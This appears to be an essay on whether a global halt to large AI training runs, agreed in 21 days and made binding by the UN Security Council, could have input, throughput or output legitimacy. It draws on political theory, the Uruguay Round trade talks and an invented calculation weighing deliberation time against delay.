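# Input and output legitimacy of global rules made in days or weeks

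## What legitimacy means for a rule made in days

Political theorists call a rule-making body legitimate when it has the right to rule. Global rules affect people in countries that may have had no part in making them, and theorists usually look for that right either in how a rule was made (who took part, who answers for it) or in what it achieves. Governments normally have years of negotiation to attend to both. They might have to reach an agreement on advanced AI in days or weeks, and it is unclear how much legitimacy of either kind it would have.

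The 21-day case is an invented example. Two governments conclude that the next generation of AI systems poses a danger that neither can handle alone. Within 21 days they agree on a worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs, the long computations that produce new models. The halt covers every run that uses more computing power than a limit the two governments choose. The United Nations Security Council, which has fifteen member states, then makes the halt binding on all states.

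Two governments write the rule and at most fifteen vote on it. More than 170 other UN members must obey it without having taken part, as must the companies and researchers in those countries. Most of these countries have no laboratory near the limit and give up little at first, but a few may have one whose next project the rule has just made illegal.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate". An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, and perceived legitimacy (which the paper calls "sociological") when people widely believe that it does. An institution can have either kind without the other. For example, a frightened public might welcome a halt that two governments had no right to impose, or resent one that they had the right to impose.

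On Buchanan and Keohane's account, an institution's right to rule means that its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to get others to comply, and that those the rules address have reasons to comply that do not depend on what a given rule says. For example, a member who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks useless. Philosophers usually hold that a state is legitimate only if people have a moral obligation to obey all its rules. Buchanan and Keohane think this standard is too strong for global institutions, because they generally do not wield coercive power. But the Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, so there is some case for asking more of it than of a trade body.

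Reasons of this kind matter because self-interest will not make every state comply. A government that thinks the halt is wise will stop its training runs anyway, and one that fears punishment will stop while others are watching. But a government that thinks the limit is in the wrong place, and could probably cheat without being caught, needs another reason to comply. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf describes the same problem inside states. His *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity* (2013) argues that the need for legitimacy grows with the sacrifice a government demands, and that belief in it may become crucial when evasion carries little risk. By that measure, the 21-day halt needs a great deal of legitimacy among the few states with something to lose, but little among most others.

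Some rules don't raise the question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the rule of the road. It hardly matters which side people drive on as long as they all pick the same one, so nobody needs to ask whether whoever picked it had the authority to. A halt to AI training differs because where the limit is set determines whose laboratories stop. Every government might agree that some halt is better than none and still reject this particular one.

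Legitimacy also depends on which body claims the right to rule. The two governments may have a right to rule their own populations, but a third country has no reason to follow a bargain between them beyond the bargain's merits. The Council at least acts under a treaty that its members' governments accepted long before anyone proposed the halt.

### Input, output and throughput

Discussions of where legitimacy comes from usually use Scharpf's terms, input and output legitimacy. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy corresponds to government *by* the people. Binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of those who must live under them, who then have reason to comply because the rules are in some sense their own. Output legitimacy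 corresponds to government *for* the people. Decisions should serve the common interest, and people have reason to obey because government can deal with problems they cannot solve alone, and cannot solve through either markets or voluntary cooperation.

Scharpf's output legitimacy has a positive side, effectiveness, and a negative side, a set of protections (individual rights, independent courts, checks and balances) that keep those in power from using it for themselves or against minorities. A halt that averted a disaster but quietly exempted the two governments' own military laboratories would do well on the positive side and fail on the negative one. Input legitimacy has a consensual form and a majoritarian form, and Scharpf points out that seeking consensus among people who want different things may prevent any effective solution. A deadline worsens this difficulty, which exists even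 without one.

Scharpf also developed the terms "input legitimacy" and "output legitimacy" for democratic states whose people think of themselves as "we", and he calls that shared identity a logical precondition of democratic legitimacy. The world as a whole has no such population. Input legitimacy for a global rule therefore has to pass through two stages, from citizens to their governments and from governments to the body that makes the rule. Either stage can fail. For example, citizens of an autocracy may have no say in how their government votes.

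Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist who studies the European Union, added a third type, throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process that turns participation into policy. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Efficacy means that officials work efficiently and competently, and Schmidt regards it as more of a technical standard than a moral one. A rule made in 21 days might do rather well on that single criterion. She also warns against confusing an efficient process with an effective policy, since slow and clumsy decisions sometimes turn out well and quick ones badly.

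Her main claim is that good results may make up for little participation, and a lot of participation may make up for poor results, but good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, by which she means oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased conduct, damages the legitimacy gained from both results and participation. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured that Commission's achievements, such as its work on enlarging the Union, and gave another argument to critics who already thought the Union undemocratic.

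*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) describes the exchange between participation and results as something the literature often assumes, and Schmidt herself wonders in passing whether the two can really be separated. She presents her criteria as normative, but she explains the exchange mostly by what citizens will see as compensation for what, which is a matter of perceived legitimacy and can be tested. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) had put more stress on the possibility that all three kinds of legitimacy could strengthen one another.

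The political theorist Jens Steffek doubts that the third category, throughput legitimacy, adds anything. Schmidt and Wood report that he sees it as a hybrid of the other two without the moral force of either, and that he questions whether popular anger at the European Union has much to do with procedure. They answer that good procedure was only ever meant to complement the other two. They concede a fair amount here, but they can still claim that bad procedure does damage, which is the part of the claim that matters most under a deadline.

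If Schmidt is right, the two governments in the 21-day case have only results to set against the missing participation, and on day 21 they have none to show. Schmidt and Wood observe that the results of governance above the state are often indeterminate in the short term. A halt to AI training is an extreme example, because if no disaster follows, people can argue for years about whether one would have happened without the halt. Until there is evidence either way, output legitimacy rests on a forecast, and outsiders have to judge whether to trust the forecasters mostly by the quality of the process.

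Accountability is the part of that process with the clearest anatomy. Buchanan and Keohane divide it into three elements:

- standards that those in charge must meet
- information that lets the people entitled to judge them apply those standards
- sanctions, meaning some power to attach a cost to failure

In the 21-day case, the standards might require that the halt apply equally to the two governments that wrote it, and that they drop it if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The relevant information would be the evidence of danger and the reasoning behind the limit, and both governments would probably classify some of it. Sanctions are the weakest element, because a small state can complain, comply slowly or vote against the two governments on other matters, but it cannot remove them from office.

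It also matters whom those in charge are accountable to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, mainly to its largest donors, and that this does not guarantee that the people its rules affect are heard. The two governments could likewise be fully accountable to each other, with inspections and penalties, and to nobody else. For this reason, Buchanan and Keohane treat accountability as one part of a broader test, the complex standard, which also includes consent and benefit.

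Governments can provide some accountability after they make a rule. Schmidt and Wood class voters' judgement at elections as input, and the reasons officials give in public forums for what they have already done as throughput. Governments that published nothing on day 21 could still publish their evidence on day 60 and face questions about it. Standards are harder to add afterwards, because the officials they are supposed to constrain would be writing them already knowing the outcome.

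### What a deadline takes out of treaty-making

Treaties are the ordinary way to make a global rule. The *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), lists 23 terms, down to the correction of errors. Seven steps matter most for legitimacy. The third column of the table reflects judgement, and some steps serve more than one kind of legitimacy.

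| Step | What happens | Legitimacy it mainly serves | In the 21-day case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A government instructs its negotiators and authorises them to act | Input | Two governments instruct their own negotiators |
| Drafting | Negotiators bargain over the text and write it | Input and output | Two delegations write everything |
| Consultation | Governments hear experts, companies, civic groups and other states | Throughput; output where it catches mistakes | A few calls, or nothing |
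| Adoption | The negotiating states settle the form and content of the text | Input | The Council votes |
| Signature | A government puts its name to the text, usually subject to ratification | Throughput, since it puts support on record | Two governments sign |
| Ratification | The state consents to be bound, usually after approval at home | Input, and accountability to parliament | None |
| Entry into force | The treaty becomes legally binding, often once enough states have ratified it | Output | The Council's decision takes its place |

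DIRCO, the South African foreign ministry, defines adoption as the act by which the negotiating parties fix what a treaty says. A state that helped adopt the text is not bound until it separately consents, for example by ratification, and this step can give people who took no part in the negotiations a say. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) describes the procedure for a state that joins a human rights treaty by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but needs no earlier signature. Depending on the country, parliament, a senate, the crown, the head of state or government, or some combination of them decides, and only then does the state send its formal instrument to the UN Secretary-General.

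Governments that have only days to make a rule would probably drop consultation first, because it takes up other people's time and a treaty is just as binding without it. They would drop ratification next, since it has to wait for legislatures and they have lawful ways around it. A state can give a definitive signature, which binds it at once. A United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties also covers provisional application, which lets states apply a treaty before it enters into force. Governments would then limit how many states take part in drafting, because each extra delegation brings objections that take time to settle.

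Even a rule made in days must be adopted in some form and enter into force, so the loss of legitimacy is mainly in input and throughput. Output legitimacy also suffers somewhat, because someone in a proper consultation might have pointed out that a developer could stay under the limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

Definitive signature and provisional application bind only the states that use them. The Security Council can bind the others. All United Nations members have agreed in advance, under the Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council determines that something threatens the peace, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

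The 21-day case assumes that the Council would treat a very large training run as a threat to the peace. It also stretches the Charter slightly, because the duty to carry out the Council's decisions falls on members. For the few states outside the United Nations, the Charter requires only that the organisation ensure they act on its principles as far as is necessary for peace. If the two governments both hold permanent seats, as the United States and China do, they need seven more votes and no veto from the other three permanent members, so nine governments could bind all the rest.

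The UN Charter entrusts the Security Council with peace and security to ensure "prompt and effective action", and it records the members' agreement that the Council acts on their behalf. A member without a seat may join the discussion, but not vote, when the Council considers that member's interests specially affected. This participation is limited, and each state gave its consent when it joined, in many cases decades before anyone had trained a large AI model. The main views of legitimacy disagree about whether consent this old and general can support a rule this specific. There is also the broader question of which criteria described here governments can meet within days, which they can meet later, and which they can never meet for a rule made that quickly.

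## The view that those bound by a rule must take part in making it

Many political theorists think that people have a duty to obey a rule only if they, or someone who answers to them, took part in making it. Some of these theorists require the consent of states, others the consent of democratic states, and others an equal say for every person the rule affects.

### Whose consent counts

State consent is the closest of these standards to existing law. Buchanan and Keohane call it the International Legal Pedigree View, which holds that a global institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it through the recognised procedures of international law. The 21-day halt does well by this standard, because the Security Council would be acting under the Charter. A stricter version requires states to reaffirm their consent periodically, which UN members have never had to do, so that they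 can check whether the institution is still doing its job.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015) gives state consent a better foundation than legality. It starts from the idea that people should have an equal voice in the rules they live under. No world body answers directly to ordinary people, and campaign groups can help only a little. States are the main large institutions that do answer to people, so for now people can have a say in global rules only through their states. Consent also binds a state as joining a club binds a member.

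This argument implies that the consenting states must be democratic, since a government that ignores its people cannot speak for them. Christiano therefore requires that the consenting states be highly representative. He also requires that they negotiate as equals, which rules out force, fraud and pressure from economic and military power. Samantha Besson, a professor of international law, similarly holds that a democratic state's consent must be free, fair and informed.

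Christiano measures fairness by whether each party's power over an agreement is proportional to its stakes, meaning how much the possible outcomes, including no agreement, could affect its legitimate interests. Countries with more people should have more say because they have more at stake, but wealth alone should not give a country more say.

Global democracy would give every person an equal say, whatever their government is like. *Global Democratization*, an essay on democracy above the state, offers three arguments for it. The first is that global democracy gives standing to the people whom collective decisions affect. The second is that it helps to solve complex problems, because proposals and criticism can come from many directions. The third, which the essay treats as more powerful, is that authority must be democratically accountable to be legitimate at all. By that standard, the legitimacy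 of many existing global institutions is already doubtful.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1999), in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, doubted that anyone could meet this standard and argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". The economist James Tobin, replying in *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), found his pessimism convincing and pointed out that member states differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies, so it is unclear what an equal say would mean. One vote per state gives a small country's citizens far more weight than a large one's. But Christiano observes that if China and Vietnam voted as a single population, Vietnam would lose control of its own laws.

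Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, rejects global democracy for a different reason. He argues that people in different states are not yet so interdependent that they can treat each other justly only under a common legal order that greatly reduces sovereignty. Because this argument depends on how interdependent people are, it is weaker for a danger that even the two strongest governments cannot handle alone. If Dahl is right, though, every global rule fails the test of global democracy, including those that took decades to negotiate, so failing it is no special objection to a rule made in 21 days.

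### Why urgency might strengthen the demand

Some defenders of participation deny that an emergency excuses governments from consultation. In *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, Lisa Poggiali (2025) argues that powerful actors use speed to avoid accountability and consolidate their power, and that democrats should deliberately go slowly to allow time for consultation. Her short article doesn't explain in detail how speed has this effect, but several arguments for the participation view do.

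One argument concerns decisions that nobody can undo. People who lose a vote on an ordinary law can campaign to repeal it, which is part of why they accept losing. If a decision is permanent, they need their say beforehand. Governments can repeal a halt to AI training but may not be able to reverse its effects. A laboratory in a smaller country might lose its engineers during the halt and never recover, while the two governments that wrote the rule keep whatever lead they had. Christiano was writing about trade, but his principle implies that higher stakes of this kind call for a larger say. The argument's obvious weakness is that a disaster following a failure to halt would be even harder to reverse.

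Haste also favours governments that already have the experts and the draft. Christiano notes that rich countries bring many specialists to trade conferences, while poor ones often cannot afford more than one representative. In the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), poorer countries did not know how weak the promised limits on farm subsidies were. He thinks conferences can partly remedy this by spreading information among the participants, and poorer countries can partly remedy it by bargaining in coalitions. Both take time. A foreign ministry with no AI specialist that first saw the text on day 19 could hardly work out by day 21 whether the limit would stop a project in its own country.

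### Consent in the Uruguay Round

The Uruguay Round is a well-documented precedent for the argument that consent under threat is barely voluntary. This negotiation, held from 1986 to 1993 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), produced the WTO. GATT worked by consensus, so any country could in principle block the outcome. Developing countries nonetheless accepted agreements on intellectual property and services that most of them had long opposed.

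Christiano, drawing on the political scientist Richard Steinberg, explains how this happened. The United States and the European Community, which together had about half the world's economic output, planned to leave the old GATT and set up a new one. Countries would be able to join the new GATT only by accepting a single package that included the agreements developing countries disliked. A country that refused would lose the trade concessions it had won over the previous forty years. In October 1990, three years before the talks ended, the trade bulletin SUNS (1990) reported that the two powers meant to use this "single undertaking" to bind developing countries to all the agreements at once.

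*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) finds that trade rounds open with bargaining under the rules and close with bargaining based on power. Steinberg calls consensus in GATT and the WTO "organized hypocrisy" because it lets states profess equality while the strongest dominate the agenda. Christiano quotes Steinberg's report that India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper concessions than they received, and that some economic models predicted a net loss for certain developing countries, at least in the short run.

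The problem grew worse in the final days. Chakravarthi Raghavan reported from Geneva in *Negotiations End, But Many Loose Ends Still* (1993) that the two powers were still settling their differences in the last 48 to 72 hours, which left most developing countries no time to bargain over market access. A European official told him that they would try to finish with 20 to 25 trading partners before the deadline and "sweep up" the rest later. One negotiator said that developing countries could not "stop the world and get off".

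Other accounts are more favorable to the outcome. In a 2015 memoir in The Wilson Quarterly, a negotiator describes round-the-clock sessions before the deadline and argues that the huge scope of the talks gave everyone a stake in their success. Raghavan, a severe critic, also reported that delegates from developing countries cheered at the end, partly from relief and partly because they expected the new rules to protect them from pressure by the major powers. Christiano agrees that developing countries benefited, although rich countries took most of the gains. Developing countries did prefer the package to being left out, but a country's signature is poor evidence that the terms are fair when the alternative is so bad that it would accept almost any terms. Buchanan and Keohane call such consent "merely nominal".

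The precedent fits the 21-day case imperfectly. The two trading powers had planned their strategy years in advance, so the pressure came mostly from unequal power, and the deadline mainly took away the chance to improve the details. Unlike in the 21-day case, ministers then had four months before they met to sign the agreements, and governments had to get them through their own procedures at home.

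The source of the threat also differs, since the two powers made the threat themselves in the Uruguay Round, while in the 21-day case the danger comes from AI systems, if the two governments are right. Consent given in the face of danger can still be valid, as when a patient agrees to urgent surgery. But Christiano gives the example of a rescuer who demands a very high price to save a drowning swimmer. The swimmer's promise to pay creates little obligation because the rescuer exploited the danger, even though he did not cause it. Similarly, a small state's agreement to the halt would carry weight if the terms contained only what the danger required, but much less if the two governments had used the danger to secure a permanent lead.

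### Objections to each standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject all three standards. They object to state consent because many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They argue that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a "legitimacy veto" over valuable institutions, even if it also protected weak states from strong ones. They add that weak states, which are a majority in multilateral bodies, generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside such bodies than inside them. This last point is a problem for critics of the 21-day halt, because if the Council refused to act, the two governments might still enforce their bargain through their own sanctions, without any vote.

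Buchanan and Keohane find the consent of democratic states more plausible, but still insufficient. Staying out of an institution like the WTO would harm many weak democracies so much that their membership is hardly voluntary. Long chains of delegation also weaken popular control. A Kenyan voter, for example, helps to choose a government, which has one vote among more than 190 when the General Assembly elects the Council's ten non-permanent members. Those members then vote on a text that two other governments wrote. At some point her influence becomes only nominal. A short deadline weakens it further, because her parliament has no time to question anyone in the chain.

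Democratic governments also answer only to their own citizens, so rich democracies could all freely consent to a rule that harms poor people in non-democratic countries. In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez makes the related criticism that Christiano's model underrates the constraints that international legitimacy should place on national democracies.

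Buchanan and Keohane adopt a strong presumption that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and they build this into their complex standard. They don't think every democracy must consent. A body set up to prevent unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected to it. By the same reasoning, a democracy whose laboratory was about to begin a dangerous run could not make a halt illegitimate merely by voting against it.

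They argue against global democracy on the grounds that there is no global public, by which they mean a worldwide community that agrees on which matters to decide together and regularly discusses them. Elections alone would not create one. Democracy also needs a free press, active civic groups and institutions that check officials. A federation of today's states would include many governments that lack legitimacy themselves.

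Christiano can accept much of this. He wants state consent reformed and does not claim that it already works well. In a reply to his critics, he describes his project as finding out how far democratic and cosmopolitan principles can go in a world where states remain central. He accepts that some states may have more power than their stakes justify if the international community needs this to decide efficiently and quickly. That could justify a small drafting group that spoke for other states, but it is much harder to see how it could justify two governments writing everything.

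### Doing nothing also affects everyone

Another objection is that requiring every state's consent lets any one state decide for all by refusing, and a deadline makes this much harder to answer. In ordinary treaty talks a refusal may do little harm, because negotiators can try again next year. When the danger is weeks away, a single government can let the time run out for everyone. The training runs then continue, and people in every country live with a danger that nobody asked them about either. Since neither outcome has universal consent, it seems that consent cannot settle the matter and that the choice should depend on the likely results.

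Christiano has the best reply. He thinks that certain aims are morally mandatory for all states, including international security and avoiding environmental catastrophe, and that states may not simply decline to cooperate on them. A state may refuse a particular treaty only if it adequately explains that the treaty would not solve the problem and some alternative might be better, or that its own costs would be crushing or severely unfair. The explanation doesn't have to be correct, as long as reasonable people could hold it, but it can't contradict the vast majority of scientific opinion or be an excuse for free riding. A state also may not hold out for its preferred scheme if doing so would defeat one that benefits everyone. Other states may put pressure on a government that has no adequate explanation, and in some cases may coerce it. The theorist José Luis Martí describes state sovereignty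 on this model as conditional on fulfilling the mandatory aims.

So no state has an unlimited veto, but someone must still ask each state and listen to its reasons, which the two governments in the 21-day case never do. This reply is harder to apply to AI, because scientists broadly agree that human activity is warming the planet, whereas experts disagree widely about how dangerous the next AI systems would be. A government that doubted the danger could easily pass Christiano's test, especially if the two governments had classified their evidence. Christiano also defends the freedom to refuse partly because it lets states experiment with different solutions, but that reason is much weaker if one failed experiment could harm everybody.

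Another reply is that a justification for acting differs from a right to rule. If a driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel, and the other passengers should let her, but she does not gain the right to decide where the car goes. The danger might likewise justify stopping a particular training run without giving every state a reason to accept the two governments' limit, their exemptions and the length of their halt.

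Delay would also be less dangerous in this case than the objection implies. The two governments can halt the runs in their own countries on day 21 without anyone else's consent. The remaining danger would come from the few other countries with a laboratory near the limit, and officials could contact all of them within days. If those countries agreed to pause, a worldwide rule could wait for a proper negotiation. Some risk would remain, because companies might move their runs abroad and laboratories elsewhere might use the time to catch up.

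### What this view implies for the 21-day case

A defender of plain state consent would accept the Council's order, provided that the Council stayed within the Charter. Someone who requires fair consent from democratic states would not accept it, because joining the UN was too general an act to count as consent to such an order. Some theorists therefore want governments to give more specific consent before an emergency. On this stricter view, the two governments may bind their own laboratories and ask other states to follow. They should also publish their evidence and hear the reasons of any state that refuses.

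Suppose a laboratory in a third country is due to finish a run above the limit on day 30. Its government has studied the published evidence, finds it weak, explains why and proposes a different safeguard. Under Christiano's test, the other states may keep arguing with that government but have no authority to make it stop the run. Defenders of participation must then either accept the risk or argue that the danger itself justifies force, regardless of who took part in making the rule.

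## The view that results justify the rule

Someone who judges rules by their results would say that the government of the laboratory's country ought to stop the run due to finish on day 30 if doing so protects people everywhere, including in that country. This would hold even if nobody had consulted that government. In Scharpf's terms, the halt would have output legitimacy.

### Common interests without a common identity

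Scharpf turned to results partly because he thought Europe could not yet have much input legitimacy. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the European Union*, discuss the version of this argument in Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999). On their reading, majority rule needs a shared identity because a minority must trust the majority to consider its interests. Government for the people needs an identifiable group with common interests, but its members need not feel that they are one people. The main question is who benefits, and a policy that serves the public interest is legitimate "whatever the procedures used to achieve it".

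Legitimacy based on shared interests suits a global rule, since people who share no identity can still share an interest in avoiding a disaster. Scharpf argues that legitimacy based on interests alone is more precarious and narrower in scope than legitimacy based on shared identity. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni doubt this, because common interests may lead countries to make long-term investments that are hard to abandon.

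Parliaments in democracies already leave certain decisions to constitutional courts and central banks because they expect better results from people who don't face elections. But Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, warns against using these examples to defend institutions above the state. A national parliament can change its central bank's mandate, whereas changing the European Central Bank's required a treaty amendment ratified by all 27 member states at the time. No parliament can change the Security Council's powers by itself either.

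### Deferring to a better judge

A rule may do good without giving anyone a duty to obey it. The philosopher Joseph Raz tries to explain where such a duty comes from with his "service conception" of authority, which *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* applies to international law.

Raz sets two conditions. The normal justification condition is that a person would act better on the reasons she already has by following the authority than by following her own judgement. The independence condition is that acting on the right reasons in the matter is more important than deciding it for oneself. A patient who takes the dose her doctor prescribes usually meets both conditions. A woman whose shrewd aunt offers to choose her husband may meet the first but not the second.

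If the danger is real, most people would probably agree that getting AI safety right is more important than letting each government decide for itself. The dispute would then be about whether governments judge better by deferring to an international rule. Lefkowitz thinks international law may have to meet only a low standard here. National politicians generally know little about people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own voters, so even a flawed international rule may treat foreigners more justly than they would. A government deciding alone about the day-30 run would count all the benefits at home and might ignore most of the risk to everyone else.

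But the two governments that wrote the halt have the same incentives. Other states have reason to defer only if the halt is less biased than their own decisions would be. This kind of authority can also vary between states. A ministry with one AI specialist might do better by deferring, while a government with excellent experts might not, and the government with experts is the one likely to have a laboratory near the limit.

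Christiano accepts that states may often have reason to go along with institutions that produce decent outcomes, but he denies that this gives them a reason to comply when they disagree with an outcome. Lefkowitz answers that a state's disagreement may come from its own bias, in which case acting on it could mean treating others unjustly. He also thinks subjects owe obedience to the people the law helps them treat justly, rather than to the law or its officials. On this view, a state would owe it to everyone its training runs endanger to comply with the halt.

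Lefkowitz adds that the law's subjects need a way to tell that the authority is a better judge than they are. In a democracy, an equal vote gives people evidence that the law is a good-faith attempt to serve everyone. International institutions can provide other evidence, such as by letting outsiders inspect how they work. He accepts that a deeply unjust state might occasionally judge better than its subjects, but he thinks they would probably not be at fault for disobeying, since they would have little reason to believe that it did. A government that ignored a sound halt because the evidence for it was classified could also be free of fault.

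### Serving the public as a democratic value

Steffek, who doubts that throughput legitimacy adds anything, argues in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest* (2015) that output legitimacy has a democratic dimension and means more than effectiveness. An institution can be very effective at helping a few people, so Steffek asks how far its results serve the public interest. For an international organisation, he thinks this depends on its ability to keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and make well-informed decisions.

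If he is right, the choice between participation and results is partly a choice between two democratic values. He also thinks serving the public may require shielding international organisations from some political pressure. A short deadline might help a little, because companies would have less time to lobby for exemptions. But it would not reduce the influence of a company whose executives already speak to one of the two governments every week. The two governments are also powerful factions, and nobody in the 21-day case is in a good position to check them.

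Steffek does not want experts to take over. He warns of "technocratic paternalism", in which officials act on the interests they assume citizens have without comparing them with the interests citizens express. He proposes allowing a broad debate about the global public interest when one is needed, while keeping powerful factions at a distance. Officials making a rule in 21 days would have to rely almost entirely on assumptions about what people in other countries want.

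### Why urgency seems to favour results

A deadline makes participation harder to arrange and delay more harmful. Someone who judges rules by their results can count that harm directly, including harm to people who would have had no say anyway. The common interest is also unusually clear when the alternative to a rule is a disaster for everyone.

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that the European Union generally avoided legitimacy problems because it could adopt only policies with broad support among governments. He also identifies some newer problems on which governments were unlikely to reach a consensus, even though none of them could cope alone. The two governments in the 21-day case would describe AI in the same way.

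In Scharpf's account, liberal political thought going back to Thomas Hobbes also treats security differently from other matters, leaving protection against external threats to an executive whose decisions are outside party politics.

These arguments explain why judging a rule by its results is attractive in an emergency, but they don't establish that it is the right standard. Governments that have consulted nobody have a motive to prefer a standard that doesn't require consultation. Haste also makes a bad rule more likely, so a short deadline is a reason to trust the rule less, even though it strengthens the case for acting.

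### The results come after the rule

On day 21 the two governments can offer only a forecast of the halt's results. If the halt's legitimacy depended on what eventually happened, no state could know on that day whether it had a duty to comply. It therefore makes more sense to judge the halt by the results its makers could reasonably expect. The forecast must cover what would happen with and without the halt, and must show that the halt meets Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit.

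Europe's monetary union shows how badly a forecast of a policy's results can go wrong. Governments adopted it unanimously, and parliaments or voters ratified it after much public debate. But the European Central Bank was to act without democratic control, so its claim to legitimacy rested on the results people expected from it. Some economists, mainly American, warned that one monetary policy could not suit such different economies, but supporters expected closer contact within the union to make the economies more alike.

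In Scharpf's account, the critics were right. The single interest rate was too high for Germany, which had a long recession, and it encouraged credit booms in Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy that ended in crisis. The bank had followed its mandate throughout. Voters mostly punished their national governments, because the effects of a badly fitting interest rate are indirect and hard to see. European policymakers also blamed national governments, and concluded that the union needed more power over them. So even ten years of results did not settle what had gone wrong, and the institutions responsible gained authority.

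The example doesn't clearly support slower decisions, since governments spent years on the monetary union and still made the mistake. But the long public debate at least brought out the objection that turned out to be correct. A government that suspected a similar flaw in the halt would have had little chance to raise it.

Even complete success would not show that the forecast was right, because a year without the predicted harm would follow whether or not the danger was real. Governments would need other evidence, such as safety tests on smaller models or accidents in systems below the limit.

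Meanwhile, the halt's drawbacks are easy to see, as laboratories stand idle and engineers leave. If a disaster happens anyway, everyone will know the halt failed. Those who imposed the halt could therefore lose output legitimacy quickly but would struggle to gain any, even if they were right.

### Whose interests count as results

Somebody also has to decide what a good result is. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni observe that few people would object to aims like fairness or high employment, but that disagreements start when governments have to trade one aim against another. They raise three difficulties for Scharpf's view of the European Union, all of which apply to the halt.

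People may misunderstand what a policy does, so what they want now may differ from what is in their interest. Political systems also often give too much weight to organised groups. A company that would lose a training run to a halt can hire lobbyists, while the much larger number of people whom the halt would each make slightly safer usually do not organise. This bias could justify overriding some national objections to the halt, just as European institutions might correct a bias within national politics.

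The last difficulty is deciding whose interests to count. If the two governments count only their own citizens, a halt that preserves their lead is a very good result. If they count everyone alive today, they would have to give more weight to people in poorer countries who might have gained from medicines or cheaper services that new models would help produce. Including future generations could change the answer again.

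A quick opinion poll could help with some of this. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni consider measuring the public's "policy mood", the direction in which people want policy to move. People can say this without detailed knowledge. Governments could probably ask people in many countries within 21 days whether they want more caution about AI. But a poll cannot settle whose answers should count, or when individual rights should override the majority. There is also a mathematical limit on combining people's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few plausible conditions, only dictatorship can always turn individual rankings into one consistent group ranking.

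Moravcsik and Sangiovanni conclude that an argument from output legitimacy has to rest on controversial claims about input legitimacy. This is less of a problem if the danger is extinction, because almost nobody would consider that a good result. It is a serious problem for the details of the halt, because people who all want to survive could still disagree about them.

### An invented example of deliberation against delay

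A small calculation with invented figures shows when more deliberation is worth the wait. Suppose governments can deliberate for 3, 21 or 90 days before they make a rule. The chance of a bad rule is 30% after 3 days, 15% after 21 and 10% after 90. A bad rule does 10 units of harm and a catastrophe does 100. Any rule, good or bad, ends the danger of catastrophe once it is in place.

If the daily risk of catastrophe is *r*, the chance of a catastrophe during *d* days of deliberation is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*d*. With a daily risk of 0.5%, this is about 1.5% over 3 days, for an expected loss of 1.5. The 30% chance of a bad rule adds 3, for a total of 4.5. The table gives the totals for each case, with the lowest in bold.

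| Case | 3 days | 21 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily risk 0.5%, bad rule costs 10 | **4.5** | 11.5 | 37.3 |
| Daily risk 0.05%, bad rule costs 10 | 3.1 | **2.5** | 5.4 |
| Daily risk 0.05%, bad rule corrected and costs 2 | **0.7** | 1.3 | 4.6 |

When the risk is high, governments should act after 3 days, even though almost a third of the rules they make that quickly will be bad. When the risk is a tenth as large, 21 days is best. Waiting 90 days is worse in every case, because the last 69 days reduce the chance of a bad rule by only 5 percentage points.

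In the last row, governments can correct a bad rule soon after making it, so its harm is 2 instead of 10, and 3 days is best again even at the lower risk. Longer deliberation is meant to avoid bad rules, which matters less when bad rules do less harm. Being able to correct a rule can therefore replace some of the deliberation before it.

The daily risks are easier to judge as yearly ones. A daily risk of 0.05% comes to about 17% over a year, and 0.5% to about 84%. If the harm from bad rules is set at 10, making a rule in 3 days is better than taking 21 once the yearly risk exceeds roughly 26%. If governments can correct bad rules, the threshold falls to about 6%. Two governments whose estimates of the danger differed tenfold could still agree to act quickly, as long as they expected to be able to correct their mistakes.

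That expectation might be wrong. Scharpf describes European law as nearly irreversible, because a new law needs broad support to pass and a few member states can then block its repeal. The 21-day halt could also be hard to reverse. If the Council's order had no end date, lifting it would take another vote, which any permanent member that benefited from the halt could veto. Whether governments have corrected the rules they made in haste is a historical question.

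If the two governments paused their own laboratories first, they would also have more time to deliberate. If a pause cut the daily risk from 0.5% to 0.05%, the best amount of time to spend on the worldwide rule would rise from 3 days to 21, unless governments could easily correct the rule.

### What the calculation leaves out

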